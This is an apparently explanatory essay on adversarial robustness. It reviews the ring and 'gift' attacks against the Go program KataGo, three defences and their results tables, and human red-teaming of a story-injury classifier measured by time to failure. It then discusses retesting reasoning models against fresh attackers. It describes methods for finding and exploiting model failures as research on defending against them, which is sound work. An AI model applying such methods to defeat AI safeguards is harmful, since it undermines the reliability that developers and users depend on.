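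KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in the discussion of the online essay *Go has been un-solved*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for lines and branching shapes, but in a ring the total can keep going round, counting the same liberties again. Two trips around a ring with five liberties would give a count of ten, so a group in danger would look safe.

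Wu found that the misjudgement disappears if he edits a position to break the ring, even when the inner group is still surrounded. He estimates that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, too few for the network to learn a better method. If he is right, this is a clear example of a long-tail reasoning failure, because the shortcut works on almost everything in the training data but fails on a rare kind of problem that people find easy.

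### Three attempts to fix it

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's official training. Since December 2022, some of its practice games (0.08 percent at first, later a few tenths of a percent) had started from positions with a ring attack under way. For the second, they alternated between training KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't rely on passing information between neighbouring points on the board.

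They then trained new attackers against each program. In this table, the last column compares all the computation used to train the attacker with all the computation used to train the program it attacked:

| Defence | New attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, to May 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
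| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

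Training the Go program KataGo on attack positions stopped the original attacker, but retrained attackers kept winning. Another year of this training didn't visibly reduce their success, though the later attackers had also trained somewhat more. The May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56 percent of its games against a retrained attacker, even when it used 65,536 search visits per move.

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. Wu explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, that similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games and are nearly always harmless. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when he changes the repetition rule, so it apparently hasn't learned that the rule matters there. Extra search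 fixes this mistake more easily than the ring problem.

The nine rounds of attack and training gave partial protection. With enough search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, so training wasn't only replacing one weakness with another. The separately trained attacker started from an early attacker that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, and it never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It still discovered a ring attack, but won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

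The nine rounds of defensive training added about 6,600 GPU-days, including the attackers trained along the way, and the separately trained attacker used 1,401, about a fifth as much. Comparing the attacker with the program's total compute gives only a twentieth, which is misleading because that total includes everything KataGo used to learn Go. The final program also lost 66 percent of its games against the original, undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, so the defensive training had made it worse at ordinary Go.

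The vision transformer's losses suggest that passing information between neighbours doesn't fully explain the ring problem. They are weaker evidence that the attack takes little compute. The 467 percent includes the original attacker's training, and the retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid network against the existing ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a similar conventional network but still vulnerable. Their test doesn't show how well the hybrid would resist an attacker trained to beat it.

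Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring attack. Wu lists many ways the positions in these attacks can differ, such as the size of the ring, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is another ring inside. He thinks an attacker will probably find one or two kinds of position and stick with them, because it gains little from finding others. If just six yes-or-no features mattered, there would be 64 kinds, and nine such attackers would cover at most 18.

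A single successful attack therefore shows that a gap exists but not how many there are. A developer could estimate how much remains to be found by training many attackers independently and applying the Good-Turing formula to the failures they find. If 20 attackers each settle on one kind of failure, and 12 of those kinds turn up only once, the chance that another attacker would find a new kind is about 12/20, or 60 percent. This estimate applies only to that type of attacker and doesn't measure how often users would encounter the remaining failures.

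### How long it takes people to find a failure

The best-known measurement for text comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The solver was a classifier that reads three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, then decides whether the new sentence introduces an injury. It was meant to catch every injury, and the attackers tried to write ones it would miss.

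The researchers trained the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also fooled the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlights influential words and suggests replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. Every version trained on the same number of examples, so the adversarial ones replaced ordinary ones instead of adding to them.

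Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which one it was. These are the average times to find a failure:

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

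The increase is well established with the tool but less precisely measured without it, where the 95 percent interval for the final classifier is 31 to 67 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that most of the remaining failures were old ones, not side effects of the training.

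Those failures also seemed milder. The worst of ten sampled failures from the original classifier referred to a character losing his only hand, while the worst from the final one only implied that someone's father had died. But only one researcher rated the examples, and ten per classifier is a small sample. When some of the researchers used the tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they tried different tricks.

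That is a reason to be cautious about the doubling. The contractors used the same methods that had produced the training data, so this was a milder test than the one the Go researchers ran with new attackers. The classifier could have learned to recognise text edited with the tool without getting much better at recognising injuries. Testing it against an attacker whose examples read like ordinary stories would help to show whether that had happened.

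### Why minutes aren't a failure rate

Time to failure can show progress when the ordinary failure rate is too low to measure. On about 100,000 ordinary story snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries, every version of the classifier missed two or three. With so few misses, a halving of the failure rate could easily go unnoticed. A contractor with the tool could find a miss in under half an hour, while finding one by reading snippets at random would take roughly 90 to 140 hours at ten seconds per snippet.

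Doubling the time an attacker needs to succeed suggests that training halved the attacker's success rate, assuming that attempts take equally long. But that rate depends on what the attacker tries, and users may ask for very different things.

In the running example, the solver fails on 819 rare kinds of problem, which make up 16.4 percent of use. Suppose a new attacker spends 90 percent of its attempts on 50 of these kinds and the rest on the other 769, and that every attempt initially succeeds. Training the solver on those 50 kinds removes those failures, so the attacker's success rate drops to 10 percent and finding a failure takes ten times as long. But the solver's failure rate in use drops only from 16.4 to 15.4 percent. An attacker that kept searching would eventually move away from those 50 kinds and find failures faster again, so it is worth letting the attacker adapt before measuring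 how long it takes to find one.

The measurement also depends on what counts as a failure. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors tended to submit examples with borderline or ambiguous injuries, especially against the more robust classifiers. If those count as failures, the measured time understates how long it takes to find a clear one. The same would happen with reasoning problems if the judge accepted ambiguous questions.

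### Attacking a reasoning model again

The language-model experiments described earlier cover parts of this test. Seirênes reduced a solver's losses on some distractors that its own attacker hadn't written, and GASP's solver recovered from many errors planted by GPT-5. These results measure a solver's accuracy under a new attack, but not how much effort a fresh attacker would need to find the remaining failures, or whether those failures would be rarer or just different.

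During Seirênes' training, fixed hints lost their effect, but hints from the evolving attacker kept working. This resembles the Go results, in which programs quickly learned to beat a fixed attacker but stayed vulnerable to one that adapted. However, Seirênes trained its attacker and solver together, so improvement in the attacker could mask improvement in the solver.

A proper comparison would use two frozen solvers, one trained against an attacker and one trained on ordinary problems with the same amount of computation. A new attacker, tuned separately for each solver, would search for problems that solver gets wrong, with the same search budget for both. Reviewers who don't know which solver failed would remove invalid problems and sort the rest by the kind of mistake. If the adversarially trained solver fails less often and makes fewer kinds of mistakes, its training probably helped against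 more than the original attacks. If it fails equally often but in different ways, the training mostly replaced old weaknesses with new ones.

Even a well-run attack measures something close to worst-case performance. KataGo came out in 2019, and many players used it for years, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring weakness. A failure in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games is a minor problem for someone analysing them, but it matters much more when opponents know how to cause it. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack from game records and won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Most people who ask a model for help with mathematics have no reason to make it fail, so a weakness that takes an attacker days to find may barely affect them.

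### Does the lesson from Go carry over to language?

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier domains for making a system robust, because attackers can make only legal moves, the programs are far stronger than people, and the game rewards resisting an opponent. Open-ended reasoning lacks these advantages, though models are very strong in some subjects. It probably also has many more kinds of failure, because a solver can misread the question, choose the wrong method or miss an unstated condition, and these mistakes can combine. If nine rounds of adversarial training didn't cover the variations on one Go attack, a few rounds are unlikely to cover the failures in mathematics, let alone in reasoning generally.

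But language models may be easier to fix than the Go results suggest. KataGo learned from its own games, where large rings hardly ever appear, while language models learn from a much wider range of human writing, including explanations of unusual cases. An experienced player can quickly teach a novice to defend against the ring attack, and a language model might be able to apply such an explanation to all the attack's variations. However, language models' trouble with irrelevant numbers shows that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee applying it.

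Results from other games are also more mixed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that some adversarially trained agents in a small game scored well against two types of new attack. The method prevents attackers from simply sabotaging the game, a problem similar to writing impossible questions. But both attacks came from the same family of methods as the training, so this is also a fairly mild test.

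The most important difference may be the computation needed to create attacks. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from. A language model can write a new problem in seconds, so developers could run far more rounds with a wider variety of attackers. They would also have to check every problem, whereas the rules of Go make checking automatic.
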